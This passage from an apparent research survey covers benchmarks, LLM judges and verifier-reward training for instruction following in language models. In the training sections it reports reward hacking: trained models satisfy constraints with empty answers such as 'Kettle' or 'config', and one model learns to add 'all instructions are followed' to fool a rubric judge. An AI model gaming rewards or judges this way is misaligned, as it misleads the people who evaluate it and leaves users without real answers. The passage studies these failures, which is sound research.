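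The most useful score depends on how the letter will be used. If the owner will read it and replace the pie with a lentil stew, 80% fairly describes how much is right. If a program sends it straight to a vegetarian customer, the hard score is a better description. ComplexBench's rule gives no credit for a good description of the wrong dish, but it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. In the *Mona Lisa* example, if the judge wrongly answers "no" to the first question, the response also loses credit for seven of the other nine.

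### Whether splitting the instruction helps

Human judges are more consistent when they answer separate yes-or-no questions about a response than when they rate it on a scale. Qin and colleagues had three experts grade responses from five models to 50 instructions, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then with yes-or-no questions. The researchers converted both kinds of grade into verdicts on which of two models had done better. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.284 with the scale to 0.532 with the questions. The experts always used the scale first, so part of the improvement may come from having already seen the responses.

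LLM judges also do better when they judge each constraint separately. On 100 FollowBench cases, GPT-4 judged whether a response met all the constraints. It agreed with the majority of three experts 88% of the time when it judged each constraint, but 67% of the time when it gave a general quality score from 0 to 10 and anything above 5 counted as a pass. ComplexBench shows a similar gap for individual questions, 87.8% against 75.2%. FollowBench's cut-off of 5 puts the general score at a disadvantage, since a good letter that breaks one constraint might well deserve a 7. A higher cut-off could have narrowed the gap.

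ComplexBench's dependency rule brought a smaller gain. The benchmark's scores agreed with people's choices between two responses 61.4% of the time with the rule and 57.4% without it.

### Constraints from real users

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WildIFEval* from real conversations instead of a list of constraints. They took the opening messages of conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models, and removed coding requests, toxic language and anything not in English. They used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how likely each message was to contain constraints, and kept the 10% with the highest estimates. They then used GPT-4o to split these messages into separate constraints. The dataset has 7,523 tasks and 24,731 different constraints, a little over three per task.

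Another model sorted the constraints into eight classes:

| Class | What the user specifies |
|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Things that must or must not appear |
| Focus or emphasis | Topics that should get the most attention |
| Format and structure | Bullet points, tables or another layout |
| Length | A number of words, characters or similar units |
| Style and tone | For example, an informal tone |
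| Persona and role | A character or point of view to write from |
| Quality | Coherence, accuracy or clarity |
| Editing | How to change an existing text and what to preserve |

The first two classes are the most common, and both concern content. Length and format constraints, which account for much of IFEval, are only part of what these users asked for.

Lior and colleagues tested 14 models, all from 2024. The best two, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, missed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of tasks. DeepSeek-V3 also judged the responses, so it could have favoured its own, but three other judges also ranked it first on a sample of 500 tasks.

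In WildIFEval, the share of individual constraints that models met barely changed with the number of constraints in a task. Harada and colleagues and Vasileva found instead that each constraint became harder to meet as others were added, but Harada and colleagues kept the request the same while adding constraints. WildIFEval users who write eight constraints probably want different things from users who write two, so the benchmark cannot show what would happen if one of them added another constraint to the same request.

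Models did worst on length constraints, especially those asking for an exact number of words. That fits the results of tests that use verifiers. But here an LLM judge did the counting, and LLM judges are bad at counting (as VIFBench shows below).

### Rubrics written by experts

In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics. The same person wrote a prompt and its rubric, so the rubric's questions should reflect what the writer meant, and other people then reviewed the rubric. One rubric, for a request about hikes in the Ozarks, includes questions about whether the response recommends five to eight hikes and whether it orders them from shortest to longest.

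The benchmark has 1,645 conversations of three kinds. In 402 of them, a single message contains at least six instructions. Another 736 test whether a model follows instructions from earlier in the conversation. The remaining 507 test whether it follows instructions in the system prompt, a message in which a developer sets rules for the whole conversation. These 507 have the longest rubrics, averaging 9.8 questions.

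OpenAI's o3-mini answers each question, and a response passes only if every answer is "yes". The table shows the share of responses that passed in November 2025, with the models' reasoning switched on.

| Model | Single message | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
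| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

With minimal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 7.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.2. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

The experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so these scores do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Each response is judged on nearly ten questions. If GPT-5 passes each one independently, its 72.8% on system prompts corresponds to about 97% per question.

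### LLMBar: when the better-looking answer disobeys

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to test whether judges notice that a response follows its instruction when another response is more attractive. Each of its 419 items has an instruction and two responses, only one of which follows the instruction. For 100 items, the researchers filtered and corrected pairs from existing datasets. They designed the other 319, the adversarial items, to mislead a judge.

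The researchers made many of the adversarial pairs by having a weaker model answer the instruction and taking the second response from a stronger source that answered a similar but different instruction. For example, a judge might see a request for one tip on storing bread, a plain response with one tip, and an elegant guide to baking bread. The researchers then discarded most of the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges found easy.

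Experts who had not written the items agreed on 94% of a sample of 80. The table shows how often automatic judges chose the right response, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, with rules such as putting compliance first | 95.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4, with the rules and reasoning before the verdict | 94.5 | 76.6 |
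| GPT-4, with the rules, its own criteria and its own answer for reference | 96.0 | 82.8 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0 | 38.0 |

A few lines of rules improved GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs by almost 8 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning removed about half of that gain, because the reasoning often focused on the superficial strengths of the better-looking response. The reward model did worse than guessing, which matters because developers train language models to produce responses that reward models score highly. The adversarial pairs are much harder than typical ones, though, so the ordinary pairs better indicate everyday accuracy.

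These judges are from 2023, but newer judges do not remove one limit of the test. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to use LLMBar in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* and found that a preferred response could still violate constraints, while the other might satisfy them all. A judge that chooses well between two responses may therefore still be bad at deciding whether either one complies.

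### VIFBench: combining a judge with programs

Su and colleagues therefore built VIFBench, in which the judge assesses one response at a time. It contains 820 labelled cases, each with an instruction and a response. The response meets all the constraints in 391 cases and violates at least one in the other 429. The instructions are English writing tasks with two to ten constraints. Each combines a countable constraint, such as a word limit, with a requirement on topic or tone.

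They compared ordinary LLM judges with a system called NSVIF, which works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that shows how they combine, for instance when one applies only if another does.
2. It decides whether each constraint needs a program or a judgement about meaning.
3. It writes and runs a program for each constraint of the first kind, and asks a language model about each of the second.
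4. A logic solver combines the results into one verdict and identifies any violated constraint.

The table shows results with GPT-4.1 as the language model throughout.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Violations passed, of 429 | Good responses failed, of 391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole instruction | 57.4% | 347 | 2 |
| Automatically improved prompt, with reasoning | 73.8% | 41 | 173 |
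| Discussion between three assigned roles | 78.4% | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF without programs | 84.1% | 81 | 49 |
| Full NSVIF | 95.0% | 23 | 18 |

The simplest judge passed 81% of the responses that violated a constraint. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting, so a response with the right topic and tone but the wrong length usually passed. Splitting the instruction greatly reduced these errors, and using programs to check the countable constraints removed most of the rest. ComplexBench reports a similar result, with added rules raising agreement with people from 82.0% to 95.4% on questions that a rule can settle.

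A judge that passes most bad responses can make models look more alike than they are. The simplest judge passed 99.5% of good responses and 81% of bad ones. If those rates held elsewhere, a model that truly complied half the time would score 90%, and one that complied 60% of the time would score 92%. With the full system's error rates, the two would score about 50% and 59%.

Su and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines precision (the share of passed responses that deserved to pass) and recall (the share of good responses that the judge passed):

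F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 makes a lenient judge look better than it is here. A judge that passed everything would have 47.7% precision and 100% recall, giving an F1 of 64.6%. The simplest GPT-4.1 judge scored 69.1%, which is hardly better. The same problem affects the result for GPT-4o-mini, a small model. With NSVIF, its share of correct verdicts rose from 54.1% to 60.4%, but its F1 fell from 66.6% to 37.3%, and Su and colleagues conclude that NSVIF made it worse. GPT-4o-mini did make many mistakes with NSVIF, such as treating the topic as something that a keyword search could check.

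Using programs does not remove the need to trust a model. The full system missed 23 violations because GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the program, and the altered version met the constraint. VIFBench also covers only two kinds of judgement, topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose because they are the least subjective. The 95% result is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would score constraints such as "make it clear" or "make it useful".

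### Agreement between judges and people

The next table compares LLM judges with human labels. The years are those of the judge models.

| Judge and benchmark | What it decides | Match with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), InFoBench | Each question | 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023), FollowBench | Whether all constraints are met | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) with rules, ComplexBench | Each question | 87.8% |
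| GPT-4.1 (2025), VIFBench, one verdict | Whether all constraints are met | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025), VIFBench, full NSVIF | Whether all constraints are met | 95.0% |
| o3-mini (2025), AdvancedIF | Each question | F1 of 0.723 |

FollowBench and VIFBench use their judges differently, so the low figure for GPT-4.1 does not mean that judges got worse after 2023. FollowBench uses its judge mainly for open-ended requests and gives it each earlier version of the instruction. VIFBench's simplest judge works without earlier versions and has to check a countable constraint in every case.

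Human judges are an imperfect standard because they disagree with one another. On FollowBench, three experts agreed 85% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4 Turbo agreed with their majority vote. This is weak evidence that the model judges better than an expert, since a majority vote is more consistent than any one expert's judgement. *DIALEVAL* (2026) reports over 20% disagreement in early human assessments of instruction following. Zeng and colleagues cite human agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm, a set of preference judgements, and 63% for MT-Bench. The MT-Bench figure includes ties as a separate verdict, so it isn't directly comparable with LLMBar's 94%.

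Expert judgement is also expensive. For the 50 InFoBench instructions, Qin and colleagues put the cost of three experts at $1,416 and their working time at 24 hours. Crowdworkers cost $187.50 and matched the experts' majority answer on 84% of questions. GPT-4 cost $19.40, took an hour and matched the experts' majority on 89%.

Agreement between LLM judges is easier to measure than their accuracy, but it is a poor substitute for it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used three small judge models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, to grade the same answers to 615 questions. The choice of judge made no significant difference to how the tested models compared. Each judge came from the same company as one of the tested models, so this is some evidence against favouritism, but it does not rule out a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for long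 answers. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, experts evaluate the same responses in three ways, using a common rubric, a checklist for each question and a preference ranking, which can reveal where the methods disagree.

Text in a response can also mislead a rubric judge into passing it. When He and colleagues used rubric verdicts as a training reward, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. Further training on experts' verdicts made the judge more robust and raised the F1 of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's.

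A judge's small errors matter most under all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a judge wrongly answers "no" to 3% of the questions that a response satisfies, and that these errors are independent. A perfect response to a prompt with ten questions would pass only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), close to GPT-5's score on AdvancedIF's system prompts. Test makers need people to check a sample of the judge's "no" answers before they attribute the lost points to the model.

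## When satisfying constraints replaces answering the request

A verifier that scores a finished model can also score the model's responses during training. Models trained this way satisfy many more constraints, but they often give worse answers to the requests.

### Training on the verifiers' verdicts

RLVR for instruction following usually rewards a response by the share of constraints it meets:

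reward = constraints met / all constraints in the prompt

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, trained models in a loop of four steps:

1. A program takes a request from an instruction-tuning dataset and adds one or more compatible constraints.
2. The model writes a group of responses, usually 16.
3. Verifiers check each response and calculate its reward.
4. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

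The average in the last step covers only responses to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Describe this kettle in exactly three paragraphs without the word 'boil'", and the model writes eight responses. Seven are good descriptions in two paragraphs, which score 0.5 each. The eighth is the word "Kettle" in three separate paragraphs, which scores 1. The average is 0.56, so training makes only the eighth response more likely.

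Pyatkin and colleagues started with a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been instruction-tuned and trained on preferences. The table shows its scores before and after training on verifier rewards.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The model kept most of its knowledge and mathematical ability, but a judge rated its answers to ordinary requests much lower. Part of the drop may be due to length, since this training often shortens answers and judges tend to rate longer ones higher.

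Some outputs were useless. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and added constraints on length, highlighting and keywords. The model kept repeating the required words in bold without attempting the problem. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to stand for.

### Constraint satisfaction against response quality

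Yoon and colleagues looked for the same problem in leading models by scoring the models' IFBench responses in two ways. They used verifiers to measure constraint satisfaction, and they averaged ratings from three judge models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which rated how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to receive lower quality ratings.

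All the models compared scored well when the prompt contained only the request. Adding a constraint lowered the quality of their answers, and the drop was largest for the models that satisfied constraints most often. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 9.33 for explaining one topic. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the verifier but scored 2.00.

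Comparing finished models cannot show that training on verifiers caused this, because the models differ in many other ways. Yoon and colleagues came closer by comparing three OLMo 3 models before and after RLVR. In all three, constraint satisfaction rose and quality fell. But that training also covered other tasks, so the constraint rewards may not be responsible for the whole change.

They then ran the training themselves, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. They used five configurations: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, and Tülu 3 8B. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Quality, now rated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell in every configuration, and the average dropped from 4.51 to 2.96.

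Training produced the largest gains in satisfaction and the largest losses in quality on constraints on words, which had been hardest for the untrained models. Responses to these constraints also became much shorter. Across all of IFBench, the average response from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152. When asked to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the trained model listed the four words with the right markers but defined none of them.

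### The term that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the condition that the response meets the constraints, and y a response. A good model should favour responses that are probable given both x and c:

P(y | x, c) = P(c | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms to maximise:

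log P(c | x, y) + log P(y | x)

The first term depends on whether the response meets the constraints, which is what verifiers check. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the verifier reward leaves out. A full three-paragraph description of a kettle and three paragraphs that each contain only the word "Kettle" both meet the constraints, so they tie on the first term. The second term is much lower for the one-word paragraphs, because a model asked simply to describe a kettle would almost never write them.

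The omitted term did fall during training. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token, given the request alone, fell from −1.50 to −5.91, equivalent to a typical token probability falling from 22% to 0.3%.

A penalty for moving too far from the starting model, like the one in InstructGPT's training, also protects ordinary answers indirectly. Yoon and colleagues gave this penalty a very small weight, 0.001, in their main runs. Raising the weight to 0.05 restored Qwen3-1.7B's quality to its original 3.98, but training then raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22% to 23.00%, so the penalty preserved quality mostly by preventing the model from learning much.

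The derivation also does not make probability a measure of quality. P(y | x) describes what a model tends to write, which may well be false or dull.

### How much loss the constraints make unavoidable

Some constraints would make anyone's answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses a word twice. Another is a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Their manual check of IFBench was meant to exclude prompts where a model couldn't both answer the request and satisfy the constraint. A prompt can still pass this check if the best answer that satisfies the constraint is mediocre.

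This makes the comparison between leading models hard to interpret. Suppose a constraint lowers the quality of any writer's response by 3 points. A model that meets it 80% of the time loses 2.4 points on average, and one that meets it 50% of the time loses 1.5. The more compliant model scores lower on quality even though both write the best compliant answers possible. The judges rate how well a response answers the request, so they may also mark down oddities that the user asked for.

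The unconstrained answers show that a model knows enough to answer the request, but not how good an answer could be under the constraint. This hardly matters for the five-number constraint, since it is easy to write a good explanation that contains five numbers. But the unconstrained tiramisu recipe is a poor standard. A fairer one would be the best compliant recipe that several skilled writers or models could produce.

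Better evidence comes from prompts on which the model had already passed the verifier before training. Its earlier responses show what quality it could reach while meeting the constraint, so the constraint alone can't explain a later drop. On these prompts, verifier training still lowered quality by 1.26 points on average. One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before this training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a sound explanation that met the limit and scored 7 for quality. After it, the model answered "config", which also met the limit but scored 1.

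Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because the earlier responses did not meet the constraints.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, applied a similar idea to models as released. They took problems in mathematics, coding and question answering that a model had solved, and turned features of its solution, such as length, method or keywords, into constraints. They then added five of these constraints to the problem and asked the model to solve it again. The model's first solution was correct and already met the constraints, so a good compliant answer existed. These tasks have correct answers, so the results do not depend on a judge's preferences.

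Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of 21 models, but with constraints added it solved only 91.4% of the problems it had solved without them. Constraints cause part of this loss, but any change to a prompt can also turn a success into a failure. When Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics prompts to be as long as the constrained ones, without adding constraints, six smaller models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems they had solved originally. With constraints, the same models solved 86.5% to 91.3%. By this comparison, the constraints themselves lowered each model's rate by about 3 to 8 percentage points.

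In another experiment, Qi and colleagues required models to include up to 16 keywords from the original solution. Eight models included over 94% of the keywords on average but solved only about 84% of the problems. A test that checked only the keywords would have missed those failures.

### Rewarding the answer as well

If the verifier doesn't reward the answer itself, the obvious remedy is to add a reward for it. Researchers have based such rewards on a model's own probabilities, a preference model, an LLM judge and content requirements for each section of a document.

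Yoon and colleagues first tried adding the omitted probability directly to the reward. Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with verifiers alone.

Their method, CALIF, rewards probability only within a band. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request alone. The method calculates the average log-probability per token of each, given the request alone. The first value is the lower limit and the second is the upper limit. During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

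| Log-probability of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the band | Share of constraints met |
| Within the band | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it meets any |
| Above the band | 0 |

The lower limit withholds the bonus from responses that fit the request worse than the starting model's attempt. The upper limit removes the incentive to write predictable filler. Both are necessary, since Qwen3-1.7B's quality was 4.01 with both limits but fell to 3.51 without the upper limit and 2.16 without the lower one.

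In the kettle example, a good description that met both constraints would earn 1.1 if it fell within the band, and the three one-word paragraphs would earn 1. But a good description that met only one constraint would earn 0.6, still less than the one-word paragraphs. The bonus therefore mainly affects the ranking of responses that meet the same number of constraints.

CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction across the five configurations from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59. This 7.66-point gain is about 43% of the gain from verifiers alone. Quality did not fall on prompts that the model had already passed, but it fell by 0.28 points on those it newly passed. That drop is not directly comparable with the 2.05-point drop under verifiers alone, because CALIF's models passed fewer new prompts and these may have been easier.

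CALIF also beat the untrained models on 40 of 45 measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, while verifiers alone beat them on 14. These benchmarks also test meaning and usefulness, so the gains extend beyond constraints that a program can check.

Pyatkin and colleagues had earlier added a preference reward. A reward model scores every response that earns any reward from the verifiers. If the score is above 7, which is about the average, the response gains 1 point, and otherwise it loses 0.5. Trained this way, Tülu 3 8B scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to its original 33.5, but only about 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 when trained with the verifiers alone. The balance between the two scores depends on the size of the bonus and the length of training, so other settings might give a better result.

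The preference reward requires running a second model throughout training, while CALIF reuses the starting model. Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a bonus from an LLM judge. For Tülu 3 8B, the bonus from the stronger of two judges gave slightly higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89% against 29.78%). The quality comparison is biased towards the judge bonus, which trained the model on the same rating prompt that later measured its quality.

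*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) extends the reward to constraints that programs cannot check. Programs check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checks whether the response meets all the other constraints, such as those on style and content. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their average, so a letter of the right length in the wrong tone would earn 0.5.

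The training data, VerInstruct, has about 22,000 instructions with 6.2 constraints each on average. A language model wrote most of the constraints by describing features of existing responses, so each instruction should have at least one reasonable answer. This avoids many of the odd combinations that come from adding constraints at random.

VerIF raised the IFEval score of an early version of Tülu 3, which had only been instruction-tuned, from 68.4% to 84.5%, and its AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. That version had much more room to improve than the one Pyatkin and colleagues used. On DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, IFEval rose from 59.9% to 75.6%, but AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The judge's checks took about 80% of the training time, although a smaller judge gave nearly as good results with much less compute.

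### Constraints tied to sections

VerIF rewards a response for answering the request only to the extent that the constraints describe what the response should contain. *LIFT* makes constraints on content a standard part of each task. Each prompt in its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, asks for a document on a given topic, and most prompts include an outline and list requirements for separate sections. For example, one section of a document on the ice hockey world championships must explain how the tournament began, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A program checks the count and the language, and an LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, reads that section and checks the explanation.

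For prompts with an outline, the score is:

score = 0.1 × share of outline requirements met + 0.9 × share of all other requirements met

LIFT-Bench has 784 tasks, and a matching training set, LIFT-Train, has 34,258. AI21 Labs, which made both, trained Qwen2.5 7B on LIFT-Train and, separately, on IFTrain, the verifier-only data from IFBench's makers. These are the results after 180 training steps:

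| Benchmark | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved results on the kind of test it was built for. The differences on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which neither set was built for, are too small to support a firm conclusion.

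The responses themselves differed far more. Under IFTrain, their median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, the model answered "China" and earned the full reward. After 390 steps, 38% of responses under IFTrain had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8, compared with none under LIFT-Train.

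Part of that contrast comes from the prompts, because LIFT-Train asks for whole documents while IFTrain often asks for something shorter. A version of LIFT-Train without outlines also avoided the collapse in length, which suggests the outlines were not the main reason.

LIFT protects less against empty responses than the paper suggests. It states that a response with perfect formatting and no meaningful content would score close to zero, but its formula puts keyword counts and language requirements in the same 90% of the score as content. If a program could check half of those requirements, a response that met that half, matched the outline and met no content requirement would still score 0.55. The judge is also lenient. It passed 45 of 78 texts that people had marked as failing their requirement. Models may learn to exploit this leniency in longer training.

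The next table compares the remedies, but the starting models and tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Reward | Starting model | Constraint score | Measure of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers only | Tülu 3 8B | IFBench, 25.5 to 44.6 | AlpacaEval, 33.5 to 21.3 |
| Added preference reward | Tülu 3 8B | IFBench, 25.5 to 30 | AlpacaEval, 33.5 to 31.6 |
| CALIF | Average of five configurations | IFBench, 27.0 to 34.6 | Quality rating, 4.51 to 4.59 |
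| VerIF | Tülu 3 8B, early version | IFEval, 68.4 to 84.5 | AlpacaEval, 7.9 to 22.0 |
| LIFT-Train | Qwen2.5 7B | IFBench, 27.0 to 27.8 | AdvancedIF, 39.2 to 40.1 |

A developer who cares about both columns has little reason to use verifiers alone. CALIF takes the fewest resources to add when a program can check most of the constraints. VerIF suits data with many constraints on style and content, and LIFT-Train suits drafting structured documents.

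### When training for reasoning weakens compliance

Training can also fail in the opposite direction, by rewarding the answer and neglecting the constraints. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level. Each problem comes with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or without commas. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met all constraints on only 50.71% of problems.

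Fu and colleagues then trained several models to reason about mathematics, rewarding them for correct answers but not for following the constraints. This table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Training | All constraints met | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Imitating long written reasoning | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
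| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |

In the third row, mathematics scores more than doubled while compliance fell by half. Three other models showed the same tendency, but their compliance started at 10% or lower and fell by only about 1 to 2 points, within the margin of error for 420 problems.

The researchers suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraints and the final answer. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all of them in 59.29% of problems, up from 43.81%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

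Later results are mixed on whether more reasoning reduces compliance. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the same models on IFEval with reasoning on and off. Reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.55 to 3.52 points. It raised the scores of three Tencent Hunyuan models by 1.48 to 3.33 points and left a fourth unchanged.

Although the average changes were small, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail for the Qwen3 models. Reasoning helped with constraints that require planning across the whole response, such as overall counts and structure, but hurt with constraints on exact form, where a single stray character causes a failure. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern could have been due to chance, but all four Hunyuan models then showed it too.

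Much of the loss on exact form came from changes in length. The loss was 8.5 points across all the Qwen3 responses, but only about 2 points when the answers with and without reasoning were similar in length.

In *ComplexIF*, from November 2026, Qwen3.5 27B and its 9-billion-parameter version both did better with reasoning, and GPT-OSS 120B did better with more reasoning effort. Reasoning may let a model plan for several constraints together and check the result.

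Both later studies changed how much a finished model reasons, whereas MathIF's main experiment changed the training. A model can become less compliant when its training rewards only correct answers, yet still comply better with reasoning switched on than off. The finding about training therefore holds for the models that Fu and colleagues trained, but it need not apply to models whose training also rewards compliance. When Peng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with VerIF, its IFEval score rose by almost 16 points. Its school maths score rose from 87.0% to 90.0%, and its score on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH fell only from 35.0% to 33.6%. They tested the two abilities separately, so these results do not show how often the model would solve a hard problem and meet its constraints in the same response.

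## Why a high score may not carry over to open-ended use

A high score on IFEval or IFBench means a model usually meets explicit, checkable constraints in a single response. In open-ended use, people often leave their purpose unstated, want several different ideas, or expect a rule to hold for a whole conversation. They may give the model tools, and their instructions may conflict with those of the company running the product. Researchers have tested models under each of these conditions, and those that handle explicit constraints well can still do badly.

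### Purposes the user has not stated

Suppose a baker asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but it is sliding because the cupcakes are still warm. Recommending cornflour would answer the request without stopping the frosting from sliding off.

The example comes from Ai2's *XYBench*, which introduces a benchmark of 8,115 questions based on misconceptions of this kind. Such a mismatch is known as an XY problem, in which someone wants to achieve X, assumes Y will do it, and asks only about Y. The benchmark has 1,557 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, 184 from related forums and 102 that the researchers collected by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the other 6,272 from WikiHow guides.

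For the forum questions, the researchers used the accepted answer and the three highest-scored answers to work out what each person really wanted. PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026), a Korean summary of the research paper, adds that GPT-5 then removed questions for which a literal answer was enough. In 42.8% of the Stack Overflow questions, the user had settled on an unsuitable approach, such as using regular expressions (search patterns for text) to read a structured XML file.

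Ai2 tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-9B, with one response per question. A judge model recorded which solutions each response contained and which one it focused on. These are the results for Stack Overflow:

| The answer | Five models | Top human answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a solution to the stated request | 75–86% | – |
| Contains a solution to the underlying goal | 59–71% | 67% |
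| Focuses mainly on the stated request | 47–57% | – |
| Focuses mainly on the underlying goal | 35–41% | 55% |

The models mentioned a solution to the real problem about as often as people did, but gave it less weight. A baker who reads three paragraphs about cornflour might miss a closing remark about letting the cupcakes cool.

The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers used the top human answers to define the goals. The judge also agreed with two human reviewers less often on what an answer emphasised (74.2% to 79.8% of the time) than on whether a solution appeared (97.5% to 100%). Both problems make the gap of at least 14 points between models and people less certain.

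When the researchers showed models two answers and asked them to pick the better one, the models chose the goal-focused answer 71% to 84% of the time, according to PyTorchKR, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that models can recognise the better answer but do not write it. However, choosing is easier than writing because one of the two answers already reveals the real problem. Prompting the model to correct any misconception made models identify misconceptions 10 to 22 percentage points more often on Stack Overflow, but barely changed what the answers focused on.

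The questions generated from WikiHow are less trustworthy than those from Stack Overflow. Human checkers found all five labels correct for 68.5% of a WikiHow sample, compared with 84.0% of a Stack Overflow sample, and WikiHow supplies more than three quarters of the benchmark. The benchmark also contains only questions with a misconception, so it can't show how often users have one. Some users have good reasons for their approach. For example, someone whose text editor supports only regular expressions would find advice about XML tools unhelpful.

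Other studies have found similar failures. In the "car wash problem", someone who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, found that the distance influenced six models' answers 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) used tasks with a hidden problem to test nine models that accept images as well as text. The models often went along with the request even when explicit prompting showed they could detect the problem. Requiring them to ask a clarifying question recovered much of the lost performance.

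*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Pu and colleagues) collects real health questions that contain false assumptions. A safe reply usually corrects the assumption and then addresses the patient's situation, instead of answering the question as written.

### The range of good answers

Suppose two cafés on the same street each ask a model for a slogan and get the same one. Each response might deserve 9 out of 10, but two different slogans would be much more useful to both owners. An owner who asks for ideas on three different days has the same problem if the model keeps giving the same ones.

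Scoring one response at a time cannot detect this. If q(y) is the quality of response y, a benchmark that collects n responses reports their average:

average quality = (q(y₁) + q(y₂) + … + q(yₙ)) / n

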